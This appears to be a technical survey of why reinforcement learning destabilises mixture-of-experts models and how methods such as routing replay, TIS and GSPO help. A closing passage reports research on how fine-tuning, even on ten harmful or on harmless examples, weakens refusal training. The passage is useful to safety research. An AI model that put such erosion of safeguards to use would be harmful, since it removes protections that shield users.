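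How much such a difference matters depends on the token. Let $p$ be the training engine's probability for it and $\varepsilon$ the difference between the engines in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Yu and colleagues show that the ratio between the two probabilities is

$$\frac{\pi(t)}{\mu(t)} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

With $e^{\varepsilon} = 2$, the ratio is 1.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 1.9 for one with probability 0.10. The size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on $p$ in their measurements. The same numerical disturbance therefore distorts the ratio far more for tokens the model gave a low probability.

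### Mismatch between engines and drift between updates

These measurements concern routing mismatch, where two engines with identical weights select different experts. Routing drift is a change in the selected experts after a gradient step, and it would occur even if both engines computed everything exactly.

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that roughly 10% of the experts selected for the same response changed after each gradient update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They report that this drift is more pronounced in deeper models.

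This 10% is not comparable with Ma and colleagues' figure, because it is the share of experts that changed, whereas they counted a router decision as different if any of its eight experts changed. Replacing 10% of the experts means replacing an average of 0.8 in every eight, which could affect up to 80% of router decisions. One gradient step may therefore change the routing considerably more than switching engines does, though nobody appears to have measured both in the same way.

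*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, by researchers at Microsoft Research and Peking University, cites the 10% figure from earlier work and does not measure it again. It adds that the gate weights can shift even when the selection stays the same. Its router shift ratio captures both kinds of change:

$$\gamma_t = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\left|\ln r^{\text{new}}_{\ell,i} - \ln r^{\text{old}}_{\ell,i}\right|\right)$$

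Here $L$ is the number of layers, the inner sum covers the $k$ experts that the old router selected, and $r$ is the probability the router gives each of them. A value of 1 means no change. If all of those probabilities fell from 0.10 to 0.08, the ratio would be 0.8. In a run on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share of tokens with unchanged routing rose steadily, which suggests that drift is worst early in the run. The paper plots this trend without giving figures, and the run used a method designed to limit the effects of drift.

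Drift occurs only when the weights change between generating a response and training on it. There is no drift if the generation and training engines take turns and each batch gets one gradient step. If each batch gets eight steps, the later ones use increasingly outdated routing. In asynchronous systems such as Prime Intellect's, drift can occur partway through a response.

Drift also changes which experts learn from a token. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that the gradient goes to the experts that the current router selects. The experts that produced the token may therefore receive no gradient from it. Mismatch has the same effect.

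### Why the importance ratios have to stay near 1

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng et al., December 2025) explains why such changes can destabilise training. A scorer grades the whole response, but the usual algorithms weight each token separately, and it isn't obvious that improving the token-level objective improves the grade.

The quantity to maximise is the expected grade $R(y)$ of responses from the policy in training. Since the responses come from the inference engine with the old weights, each one needs an importance ratio for the whole sequence:

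$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y)}\,R(y)\right]$$

This ratio is the product of every token's ratio, so small deviations from 1 can compound into very large or very small values over thousands of tokens. For 10,000 tokens, the product is about 22,000 if each ratio is 1.001 and about 0.00005 if each is 0.999.

Writing each token's ratio as $1 + \delta_t$ suggests a way out. When every $\delta_t$ is small, one can ignore their products with each other:

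$$\prod_t (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

The right-hand side is a sum of separate token terms, and apart from a constant it is what the token-level objective uses:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{token}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\,R(y)\right]$$

A constant has no gradient, so the two objectives have approximately the same gradient as long as the ratios stay near 1. For three tokens with ratios of 1.01, 1.02 and 0.99, the exact product is 1.0199 and the approximation gives 1.02. The error is much larger if the ratios are 2.4, 0.5 and 1.3, where the product is 1.56 and the approximation gives 2.2. When the ratios are this far from 1, a step along the token-level gradient may no longer improve the expected grade.

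Each ratio has two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

The first factor, engine discrepancy, compares the training and inference engines with the same old weights. The second, policy staleness, compares the new weights with the old ones in the training engine. Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.20, the training engine gives it 0.16 with the same weights, and an update raises the training engine's probability to 0.24. The factors are 0.16/0.20 = 0.8 and 0.24/0.16 = 1.5, and the full ratio is their product, 1.2.

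In a sparse model, each of the three probabilities also depends on a set of experts. Let $e^{\mu}_{\text{old}}$ be the experts that the inference engine selected, $e^{\pi}_{\text{old}}$ those that the training engine selects with the old weights, and $e^{\pi}_{\text{new}}$ those that it selects with the new ones. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e^{\mu}_{\text{old}})} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid e^{\pi}_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}$$

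Mismatch makes the numerator and denominator of the first fraction use different experts, and drift does the same in the second. Either can push its fraction far from 1 even when the weights have barely changed.

The usual form of GRPO uses only the second factor, and its clipping only partly protects against drift. Suppose drift from a change of experts raises a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.60, a ratio of 2.4. If the response did better than average, clipping removes the token's gradient. If it did worse, with an advantage of −1, the PPO formula takes the lower of −2.4 (unclipped) and −1.2 (clipped). The token then keeps its full weight of 2.4, so the update penalises it more than twice as heavily as it would without the drift.

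The argument explains why smaller gaps are better, but not how small they must be. The condition is hard to meet for long responses. At Ma and colleagues' average divergence of 0.0015 per token, the divergence over 10,000 tokens adds up to about 15, which puts a typical sequence ratio near $e^{-15}$, or 0.0000003. Even the dense model's figure gives $e^{-6.4}$, or about 0.002. The ignored terms are therefore far from negligible in ordinary long runs. Many of these runs train well, so the approximation can't by itself predict which runs will fail.

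The December paper also revises the team's earlier position. In July, *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* called GRPO's objective "ill-posed" because an importance ratio corrects a distribution only on average over many samples, and each token position supplies just one. It concluded that the ratio should apply to whole responses. By December, the team considered token-level ratios sound as long as they stay near 1 and include the discrepancy between engines.

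The experiments support that last condition. Zheng and colleagues deliberately widened the gap between engines by using 8-bit generation, and took one gradient step per batch. The run with the full ratio remained stable, but training collapsed quickly when they removed the engine factor.

### What collapse looks like in the logs

Ma and colleagues list when each of their runs collapsed. All the runs in this table used GRPO without any correction for mismatch.

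| Starting model and task | Gradient steps per batch | Best score at step | Collapse at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, mathematics | 1 | 100 | 105 |
| The same, router frozen | 1 | 115 | 120 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base after instruction tuning, mathematics | 1 | 55 | 60 |
| The same | 8 | 100 | 120 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base after training on long reasoning, mathematics | 1 | 25 | 40 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software engineering | 1 | 70 | 90 |
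| DeepSeek-V2-Lite after training on long reasoning, mathematics | 1 | 55 | 100 |

In several cases the score peaked only five steps before the collapse, so a rising score doesn't show that a run is safe. These are single runs, and the step numbers would probably vary with the seed. The run with eight gradient steps per batch also had a lower learning rate, so its later collapse doesn't mean extra steps help.

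The gap between engines is an earlier warning sign. In the runs that collapsed, the divergence and the share of extreme tokens rose during training. In the instruction-tuned model with one gradient step per batch, more than 10% of tokens were extreme after step 60, about 400 times the share in the released Qwen3-30B-A3B. In stable runs, the share stayed below 0.01%.

Another common signal is token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell sharply in Zheng and colleagues' collapsed run. In Ma and colleagues' unstable runs, entropy and response length fluctuated heavily, and gradients were larger than in stable runs. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), on Baidu's multimodal model, describes entropy rising or falling sharply early in training. It attributes this to both the gap between engines and overfitting to easy prompts,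 citing earlier studies. An entropy alarm should therefore respond to sudden rises as well as falls.

Collapse is often permanent. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* reports that returning to earlier checkpoints, adjusting the clipping range, allowing longer responses and switching prompts all failed to rescue a collapsed run. The damage had presumably begun before the scores fell, so checkpoints from well before the first warning are worth keeping. Runs do sometimes recover. In the Microsoft and Peking University experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B, GRPO's validation score dropped sharply between about steps 200 and 500 and then partly recovered, though the trained model averaged 71.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 74.2% before training.

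### How much of the instability comes from routing

Training and inference engines also disagree on token probabilities for dense models, which have no router. Qi and colleagues used a dense 1.5-billion-parameter model to generate 32 responses to each question in two competition mathematics sets, then recalculated the token probabilities in a training engine. The two sets of probabilities clearly diverged in BF16. They were much closer in FP16, a 16-bit format with a smaller range but eight times finer steps between neighbouring numbers. Benchmark accuracy was about the same in both formats, so ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the problem.

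They conclude that the precision of BF16 is the root cause of the mismatch. This is compatible with the evidence on routing, since a flip also begins with a small rounding error, which the router in a sparse model can turn into a large one. If the gaps between experts' scores near the cut-off are evenly spread, rounding errors one eighth as large should cause roughly one eighth as many flips, though each remaining flip would do as much damage as before.

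Routing does not explain all of the instability. When Zheng and colleagues made the training engine use the inference engine's experts but did not correct for the gap between the two engines, training failed quickly. With 8-bit generation, the other numerical differences were evidently enough to cause the failure. *Miles v0.1* also warns that matching the experts may achieve little in asynchronous training, where much of the gap has other sources.

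A mismatch doesn't always lead to collapse. *Relax* (2026), a report on an asynchronous training system, compared runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B in two software frameworks, with and without matched experts. Matching reduced the gap in log-probabilities by about 38%, but all four runs followed the same reward curve, so the larger gap was harmless at least for as long as the runs lasted.

Ma and colleagues' run still failed with the router frozen, as the table shows. They infer that the whole model deteriorates, not just the router. That may be true, but the result doesn't rule out routing as a cause, because a frozen router still has near-ties that the two engines can resolve differently, and its inputs still change with every update.

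A growing gap in the logs does not prove that the gap caused the collapse. By Yu and colleagues' formula, a failing model that samples more low-probability tokens would show larger ratios even if the numerical errors stayed the same. Experiments that change the routing provide better evidence. Ma and colleagues' runs with matched experts did not collapse, but Zheng and colleagues saw no gain from matching when they took one gradient step per batch.

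Opinions also differ on which routing problem matters more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, calls the effect of expert changes on importance ratios the dominant cause of failure, and lists disagreement between engines and overuse of a few experts as separate causes. Ma and colleagues consider disagreement between engines the primary cause. Most of their collapsed runs took one gradient step per batch, which rules out drift between generation and training, so drift can't have caused those failures. Other collapsed runs can be tested the same way. If a run still collapses with one gradient step per batch and no asynchronous generation, the cause is something other than drift.

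## Methods that stabilise reinforcement learning

The most reliable way to avoid drift is to finish generation before training starts and take one gradient step per batch, but this is slow. Most other remedies keep the training schedule unchanged and address only one of the two factors of the importance ratio, which are the discrepancy between the inference and training engines and the change in weights since the rollout.

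| Method | What it does | Acts on the gap between engines | Acts on changes after updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling (TIS) | Reweights each token by the two engines' probabilities | Yes | No |
| Clipping | Drops tokens whose probability has already moved far enough | No | Yes |
| GSPO | Uses one ratio for the whole response | No | Yes |
| RSPO | Gives less weight where routing has changed | No | Yes |
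| Routing replay, R2 | Reuses the experts that the training engine selected with the old weights | No | Yes |
| Routing replay, R3 | Reuses the experts that the inference engine selected | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive Routing Replay | Replays a forecast of the selection | No | Yes |
| FP16, matched kernels | Shrinks or removes rounding differences | Yes | No |

### Truncated importance sampling and clipping

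GRPO usually leaves the engine discrepancy out of its ratio. TIS puts it back by multiplying each token's term in the loss by

$$\rho_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)},\ C\right)$$

In the earlier example, where the engines assigned probabilities of 0.20 and 0.16 to a token, the token gets 0.8 of its normal weight. With probabilities of 0.05 and 0.60, the ratio would be 12, and a few such tokens could dominate the gradient. The cap $C$ prevents this but introduces some bias, because tokens above the cap count for less than they should. Ma and colleagues set $C$ to 2. Zheng and colleagues apply a cap of 5 to the full ratio, including the factor for changed model weights.

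TIS takes little extra compute because it uses probabilities that the inference engine has already computed. But the training and inference engines still select different experts, and the gradient goes to those the training engine selected.

Clipping takes a slightly different form in MiniRL, a stripped-down algorithm that Zheng and colleagues use for their experiments. The full ratio sets each token's weight, and a separate ratio decides whether the token counts at all:

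$$r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}, \qquad M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{A} > 0 \text{ and } r_t > 1 + \varepsilon_{\text{high}} \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat{A} < 0 \text{ and } r_t < 1 - \varepsilon_{\text{low}} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A token with $M_t = 0$ contributes no gradient. With the clipping thresholds used, 0.27 and 0.2, this happens to a token in a good response once its probability has risen by more than 27%, and to a token in a bad response once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. With one gradient step per batch, the probability ratio $r_t$ is always 1, so clipping never applies. With two or four steps, runs without clipping collapsed early.

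Zheng and colleagues also tested dividing each response's loss by its length, as GRPO does. Training stayed stable, but the scores were lower. With this division, the token-level objective no longer matches the reward for the whole response.

### One ratio for the whole response

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with a single one, the geometric mean of all the token ratios in a response of $T$ tokens:

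$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\right)^{1/T}$$

The exponent $1/T$ is essential. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) describes its purpose as containing the exponential growth of the plain product. In the earlier example of 10,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.001 each, that product was about 22,000, but the length-normalised ratio is 1.001.

The geometric mean also reduces the effect of a flipped expert. Suppose a routing change gives one token a ratio of 2.4 and every other token has a ratio of 1. In GRPO, that token can get 2.4 times its normal weight. In GSPO, $s$ for a response of 10,000 tokens rises to only 1.00009, and *HISPO* (2026) shows that every token's gradient is multiplied by this same factor.

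GSPO needs very narrow clipping limits because $s$ stays so close to 1. Ma and colleagues use 0.9997 and 1.0004. A good response with $s = 1.001$ exceeds the upper limit, so none of its tokens contribute to the update, even those whose probabilities had hardly changed. Critics see this as the method's main weakness. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* argues that clipping whole responses can discard useful gradients, and *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* adds that a shared ratio makes it harder to tell which tokens deserve credit.

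GSPO may work mainly because its clipping excludes responses whose sequence ratio has drifted too far from 1, rather than because it weights the remaining responses by that ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GSPO-style clipping, once with the sequence ratio as a weight and once without it, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. That makes sense if the clipping limits are as narrow as Ma and colleagues' are, since most of the remaining weights would then be close to 1.

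Both probabilities in $s$ come from the training engine, so GSPO doesn't correct for disagreement between engines. With one gradient step per batch, $s$ is exactly 1. Even with several steps, GSPO doesn't guarantee stable training. When Ma and colleagues started from a model trained on long reasoning and took four steps per batch, training with GSPO collapsed at step 90.

### Weighting by router shift

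Neither token probabilities nor their geometric mean show directly whether the routing has changed. Router-Shift Policy Optimization (RSPO), the method in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, uses the router shift ratio $\gamma_t$, which is 1 for unchanged routing and falls as the router's probabilities move. For a response that did better than average, its weight is

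$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \gamma_t\, \min\big(w_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t)\big)\right)^{1/T}$$

where $w_t$ is the ordinary token ratio. If $\gamma_t$ is 0.5 for a tenth of the tokens and 1 for the rest, the response's weight shrinks by a factor of $0.5^{0.1} \approx 0.93$. The paper presents this as reducing the influence of drifted tokens, but the formula combines all the tokens into one weight, so the whole response loses 7%.

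The equation in the RSPO paper divides by $\gamma_t$ for below-average responses, which would raise the penalty when routing has drifted. The accompanying code appears to multiply by $\gamma_t$ for both above-average and below-average responses. Anyone reimplementing RSPO should probably follow the code.

For training to stay stable, the software has to treat $\gamma_t$ as a constant and give it a floor. Letting gradients flow through $\gamma_t$ made a small test model collapse after about 40 steps. Floors of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a floor of 0.2 suppressed too much of the signal.

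With two gradient steps per batch, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 77.1% on five mathematics benchmarks after training with RSPO, compared with 76.4% for GSPO and 71.5% for GRPO. The GMPO variant, which like RSPO takes a geometric mean and clips individual tokens but lacks the router term $\gamma_t$, also scored 76.4%. The router term therefore adds at most 0.7 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance on these benchmarks.

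### Routing replay

Replay controls the routing directly by recording which experts ran for each token and making the training engine use them again. One version, R2, takes the record from the training engine when it recalculates the old probabilities before the first update. The other, R3, takes it from the inference engine during generation and uses it for both that recalculation and every gradient step.

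R3 copies only the selection. With $I^{\text{infer}}$ as the recorded mask and $s$ as the training engine's own router scores, the gate weights are

$$g_i = \frac{I^{\text{infer}}_i\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} I^{\text{infer}}_j\, e^{s_j}}$$

Since the scores are the current ones, the router still gets a gradient. *Router Drift Control* works it out for a layer with output $y$:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\,\big(E_j(x) - y\big) & \text{if expert } j \text{ is in the recorded set} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

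In the near-tie from the previous section, the inference engine selected experts 1 and 2, while the training engine computes scores of 2.0, 0.998, 1.0 and −1.0 and would select experts 1 and 3. Under R3, the training engine runs experts 1 and 2 instead, with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If they return (4, 0) and (0, −2), the output is (2.93, −0.54), and its derivative with respect to expert 2's score is 0.27 × (−2.93, −1.46), or about (−0.79, −0.39). Training can therefore raise or lower the router's score for expert 2, but this token provides no gradient for expert 3's score, although the training engine would otherwise select that expert.

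Another method copies the old router scores as well. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* reports that this cuts the router off from the gradient altogether. Copying the scores, replaying only the selection, and freezing the router all failed to make training satisfactorily stable on a 385-million-parameter model. That model selects one expert out of eight, though, so the result may not apply to Qwen3.

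R3 removes the jumps that occur when training and inference select different experts, but ordinary rounding errors remain. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that the layer inputs, router scores and expert weights can still differ from those in the inference engine.

### Results with R3

Ma and colleagues trained models based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics for 180 steps. The table gives the best average over four benchmarks, in per cent, with the step at which the run collapsed in brackets. Each step is one batch of 2,048 responses, whether the batch gets one gradient update or eight.

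| Method | Instruction-tuned, 8 updates per batch | Instruction-tuned, 1 update | Base model, 1 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.8 (120) | 62.2 (60) | 61.7 (105) |
| GRPO with TIS | – | 66.2 (105) | 69.2 |
| GSPO | 66.8 | – | – |
| GRPO with R3 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| GSPO with R3 | 69.0 | – | – |
| GRPO with TIS and R3 | – | 70.1 | 69.2 |

No run with R3 collapsed, including those in software engineering, where the model edited and tested code for up to 50 rounds. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects, GRPO reached 31.8% before it collapsed, and GRPO with R3 reached 38.6%. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, R3 raised the mathematics average from 23.6% to 26.4%.

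Each score comes from the run's best checkpoint, which Ma and colleagues chose using the same benchmarks they report. They tested the mathematics runs every five steps, so a run that lasted to step 180 had 36 chances at a high score, while one that collapsed at step 60 had 12. Each result also comes from a single run. Checkpoint selection and variation between runs could explain the 1.3-point gap between GRPO with R3 and GSPO, but the gap between R3 and a collapsed run is too large for that.

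Adding TIS to R3 lowered the score in both settings. Ma and colleagues suggest that little discrepancy remains for TIS to correct once the experts match.

### The Qwen team's conflicting results

Zheng and colleagues ran longer experiments on a fine-tuned version of the same base model, with one to eight gradient steps per batch.

| Gradient steps per batch | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | R3 gives no gain; R2 doesn't apply |
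| 2 | R2 does better than R3 |
| 4 and 8 | R3 does better; R2 does not stay stable |

With one step per batch, R3 narrowed the gap between the engines but didn't improve the scores, and it lowered them when combined with GRPO's division by length. This contradicts Ma and colleagues' results. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations: Ma and colleagues trained for only 180 steps, and they generated rollouts in 16 bits, which is a milder test than the Qwen team's 8-bit generation.

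The baselines also differ, which may explain much of the conflict. MiniRL already corrects for the discrepancy between engines, but Ma and colleagues' plain GRPO does not. In their runs on the base model, GRPO with TIS scored 69.2% both with and without R3, which agrees with the Qwen team's finding. R3 did help on the instruction-tuned model, where TIS alone failed to prevent a collapse. With one step per batch, R3 looks most useful when there is no other correction or the other correction isn't enough.

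Zheng and colleagues also explain why replay might do harm. Replay trains the model with the recorded experts, but people will run the finished model with its natural routing. This biases the objective, because it is optimised for a slightly different model. R2 has no bias on the first gradient step on a batch, since its recorded experts are the ones the training engine would select anyway. R3 can be biased from the first step because its recorded experts come from the inference engine, which may select different ones. Both versions are biased on later steps.

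Zheng and colleagues suspect that this explains the results in their table. With two steps per batch, half of the R2 updates are unbiased, and there is little drift for R3 to correct. With four or eight steps, keeping the ratios near 1 matters more than avoiding bias. This explanation fits the results, but it remains a hypothesis because they did not measure the bias separately.

The number of steps per batch seems to affect speed more than quality. Once training was stable, runs with one step per batch reached similar peak performance to runs with several. Zheng and colleagues also used R2 in three runs of a small Qwen3Next model, each starting from reasoning examples written by a different large model. All three runs ended at about the same level.

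### Dropping the responses that drifted most

*Router Drift Control*, from October 2026, compares TIS and R3 again on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 8-bit generation. It also tests a method of its own, which leaves the routing alone and discards a few responses. For each response, the software works out what share of the selections in layer $\ell$ went to each expert $e$, once in the inference engine ($u^{\mu}$) and once in the training engine ($u^{\pi}$). The drift score is

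$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{e} \left|u^{\mu}_{\ell,e} - u^{\pi}_{\ell,e}\right|$$

Before each update, the trainer drops the 8% of responses with the highest scores among responses of similar length. The score compares totals, so it misses cases where two experts exchange tokens. The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Method | 1 update per batch | 4 updates | 16 updates | Asynchronous |
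|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.2 | 50.8 | 40.0 | 50.7 |
| GRPO with R3 | 65.4 | 57.9 | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with TIS | 71.3 | 60.3 | 62.9 | 54.8 |
| GRPO with TIS and filtering | 72.4 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 59.6 |

TIS beat R3 in every column, and by 14 points at 16 updates. Results from the asynchronous runs were mixed, with R3 scoring 68.7% on the previous year's AIME and TIS 65.0%. R3 prevented the collapse that occurred with plain GRPO after about 100 steps, but R3's accuracy declined late in the run.

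This supports the Qwen team's point about precision. Generating in 8 bits adds errors unrelated to routing, which R3 does not correct. But the study leaves out R3 with TIS, the combination that worked for Zheng and colleagues at four and eight steps. The scores again come from the best checkpoints, and TIS did better with 16 updates than with four, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise.

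*Router Drift Control* gives another reason to look at routing as well as probabilities. If two experts return the same output for a token, swapping them leaves every probability and importance ratio unchanged, but the gradient goes to a different expert. This case is extreme, but it shows why a ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the right experts are learning.

### Predicting the next selection

A recorded selection gets older with every gradient step. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PR2*, try to record the experts that the router is about to prefer. Their method, Predictive Routing Replay, gives each router a second matrix $W_p$ of the same size, which starts at zero. When the old weights process a token with layer input $h$, the software selects experts from the sum of the router's scores and the predictor's correction:

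$$\hat{I} = \mathrm{TopKMask}\big(hW_{\text{old}} + hW_p,\ k\big)$$

The gradient steps then replay $\hat{I}$ with the predictor switched off. After the first update on a batch, the software compares the predicted distribution over experts, $\hat\rho$, with the one that the updated router gives, $\rho$, and trains the predictor to close the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_p = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_t\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho_\ell \,\|\, \hat\rho_\ell\big)\right]$$

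This loss updates only $W_p$. With one step per batch, there is no later router to predict, so the method has no training target.

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics and averaged four competition benchmarks, in per cent.

| Method | 2 updates per batch | 4 updates | 8 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.7 | 30.6 | 30.3 |
| GSPO | 35.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with R2 | 37.6 | 33.2 | 33.7 |
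| GRPO with Predictive Routing Replay | 46.8 | 46.2 | 41.9 |

The gain of 8 to 13 points over R2 is surprisingly large for such a small change in routing. At two updates per batch, the replayed experts exactly matched the current router's choice in 91.5% of decisions, compared with 88.8% for R2. The gains were far smaller on the other models, at 1.2 to 3.4 points on Moonlight-16B-A3B and under one point on OLMoE. The main comparison doesn't include TIS, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a simpler correction would have produced. The idea is promising, but another group needs to replicate the Qwen3 result.

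### Removing the numerical differences

If both engines computed exactly the same numbers, there would be no discrepancy to correct. The easiest way to reduce the discrepancy is to train and generate in FP16 instead of BF16, as Qi and colleagues recommend. *Relax* supports FP16 training for this reason. The drawback is that FP16 has a smaller range, so the software has to rescale the loss to keep small gradients from rounding to zero.

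Another partial fix is to use 32-bit precision in the output layer, which turns the final vector into token probabilities. Ma and colleagues credit this fix to MiniMax-M1's developers. It makes the probabilities more precise, but the output layer comes after the last router, so the fix can't prevent numerical differences from changing which expert a router picks.

Matched kernels bring generation and training closest to exact agreement. *Router Drift Control* lists work on operations whose results don't depend on the batch size or on how many GPUs share a matrix, and on a pairing of the inference engine vLLM with the training library TorchTitan that gives bitwise identical results. Such kernels are usually slower, and they can't give exact agreement when generation runs in 8-bit precision and training in 16-bit. They also have no effect on drift, but they would make both TIS and R3 unnecessary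 for a run with one step per batch.

### What replay costs, and which tools support it

In Ma and colleagues' speed test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, R3 added 3.45% to the time per token, counting generation, training and data transfer. Its record of the experts used for each token takes 768 bytes (2 bytes for each of 8 experts in 48 layers), which is 1/128 of the attention cache for the same token. The records are stored in CPU memory, and their machines needed about 2.5 GB for them during generation and 1.5 GB during training.

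Moving the records is a bigger problem than storing them. A batch of 2,048 responses of 10,000 tokens each produces nearly 16 GB of records, while the text itself takes less than 0.1 GB. *Miles v0.1* calls the records "cheap to replay but expensive to carry", and the transfer code in *Relax* was rewritten to send them directly between GPUs.

In tasks with several rounds, such as repairing software, the inference engine keeps its attention cache between rounds. Ma and colleagues store the expert selections with the cache, so the engine doesn't have to reprocess the conversation to recover them. *Miles v0.1* also covers whole episodes.

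Replaying expert choices is harder in asynchronous systems when new weights arrive in the middle of a response. The inference engine normally reprocesses the existing text with the new weights before it continues, and this can select different experts. The early tokens then have two records of expert choices, one from when they were generated and one from when the cached vectors that later tokens use were recomputed. A single training pass can replay only one of these records.

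Ma and colleagues describe three ways to stay consistent. The trainer can process the response twice, once for each part, which takes extra computation. The inference engine can replay the old selection while it reprocesses the text, which requires changes to the engine. Or the engine can keep the old cache, which is simple, but the new weights then use outdated vectors. They report no training results for any of these. *Stale but Stable* tests R3 with GSPO in asynchronous training and reports that the score fell only slightly, from 34.0 to 33.1, as the lag grew from 1 to 8.

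Only a few training frameworks support router replay so far. According to Swift's documentation page *Router Replay (R2/R3)*, replay is off by default and can be set to R2 or R3. It requires Megatron for training, with version 0.16.0 or later of its core library. R3 also needs vLLM 0.14.0 or later, because older versions don't return the selected experts. Miles has a similar setting for R3 with SGLang. Ma and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues, built their versions in VeRL. Someone whose training code uses FSDP may have to implement replay themselves, while TIS and GSPO need changes only to the loss.

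### Models above 100 billion parameters

All the comparisons above use models of about 30 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of larger models say which methods they used but seldom report what happens without them. Ring-1T's developers used IcePop, which drops tokens on which the engines disagree too much. Prime Intellect discarded responses generated across too many versions of the model. Xiaomi, where Ma and colleagues developed R3, used it to train the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash. For the later MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi froze the router, although freezing alone had not prevented collapse in Ma and colleagues' test on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. ReLibra also replays routing on Qwen3-235B-A22B, but its published gains are in speed.

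Larger models may be harder to stabilise. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* reports that drift grows with depth, and Qwen3-235B-A22B has 94 layers, about twice as many as Qwen3-30B-A3B. A method that barely stabilises the small model may not stabilise the large one.

### Choosing among the methods

The evidence supports starting with the simplest set-up and adding a remedy only for a fault that shows up in the logs.

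1. Start with one gradient step per batch, no asynchronous generation, and TIS with a cap between 2 and 5. Zheng and colleagues found this kind of set-up the most stable, even with 8-bit generation. Generate in 16 bits if memory allows. Record the divergence between engines, the share of extreme tokens and the token entropy from the first step.
2. If the divergence keeps rising, reduce it at the source. Try FP16 or matched kernels if both engines support them, and R3 if they don't. GSPO, RSPO and R2 can't help at this stage, because there is no drift between updates to correct.
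3. If training is stable but too slow, take two gradient steps per batch with clipping and R2. For four or more steps, use R3 instead, and keep TIS switched on, particularly with 8-bit generation. Where the software has no replay, GSPO is the best-tested substitute, combined with a correction for the gap between engines.
4. Before moving to asynchronous generation, find out how the software handles recorded experts when the weights change mid-response. If it mixes old and new records, TIS with filtering of the most drifted responses is the safer choice.
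5. Compare methods at a fixed step or choose checkpoints on separate problems, with at least two or three seeds. A difference of one or two points between the best checkpoints of single runs is not a reason to switch.

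## What fine-tuning does to refusal and other safety training

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests before release, but fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the run is stable and makes the model better at its task. The finding dates from a 2024 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* According to *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), as few as ten harmful examples led to compliance rates above 90% on safety benchmarks, while the models kept their general abilities.

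Harmless training data can weaken refusals too. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies that found this and treats it as an established problem. It is hard to prevent because the data contains no harmful text for a filter to remove.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations that researchers have proposed for why fine-tuning can weaken safety training, none of which involves a router. Safety training may change mainly the first few tokens of a response, or only a small share of the weights. A model may also slip back towards its pre-training, which used far more data than its safety training did.

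### What could differ in a sparse model

In a mixture-of-experts model, fine-tuning can affect refusals by changing the experts, the router or the attention layers. Training only the attention layers can still change which experts run, because it changes the vectors that reach the router.

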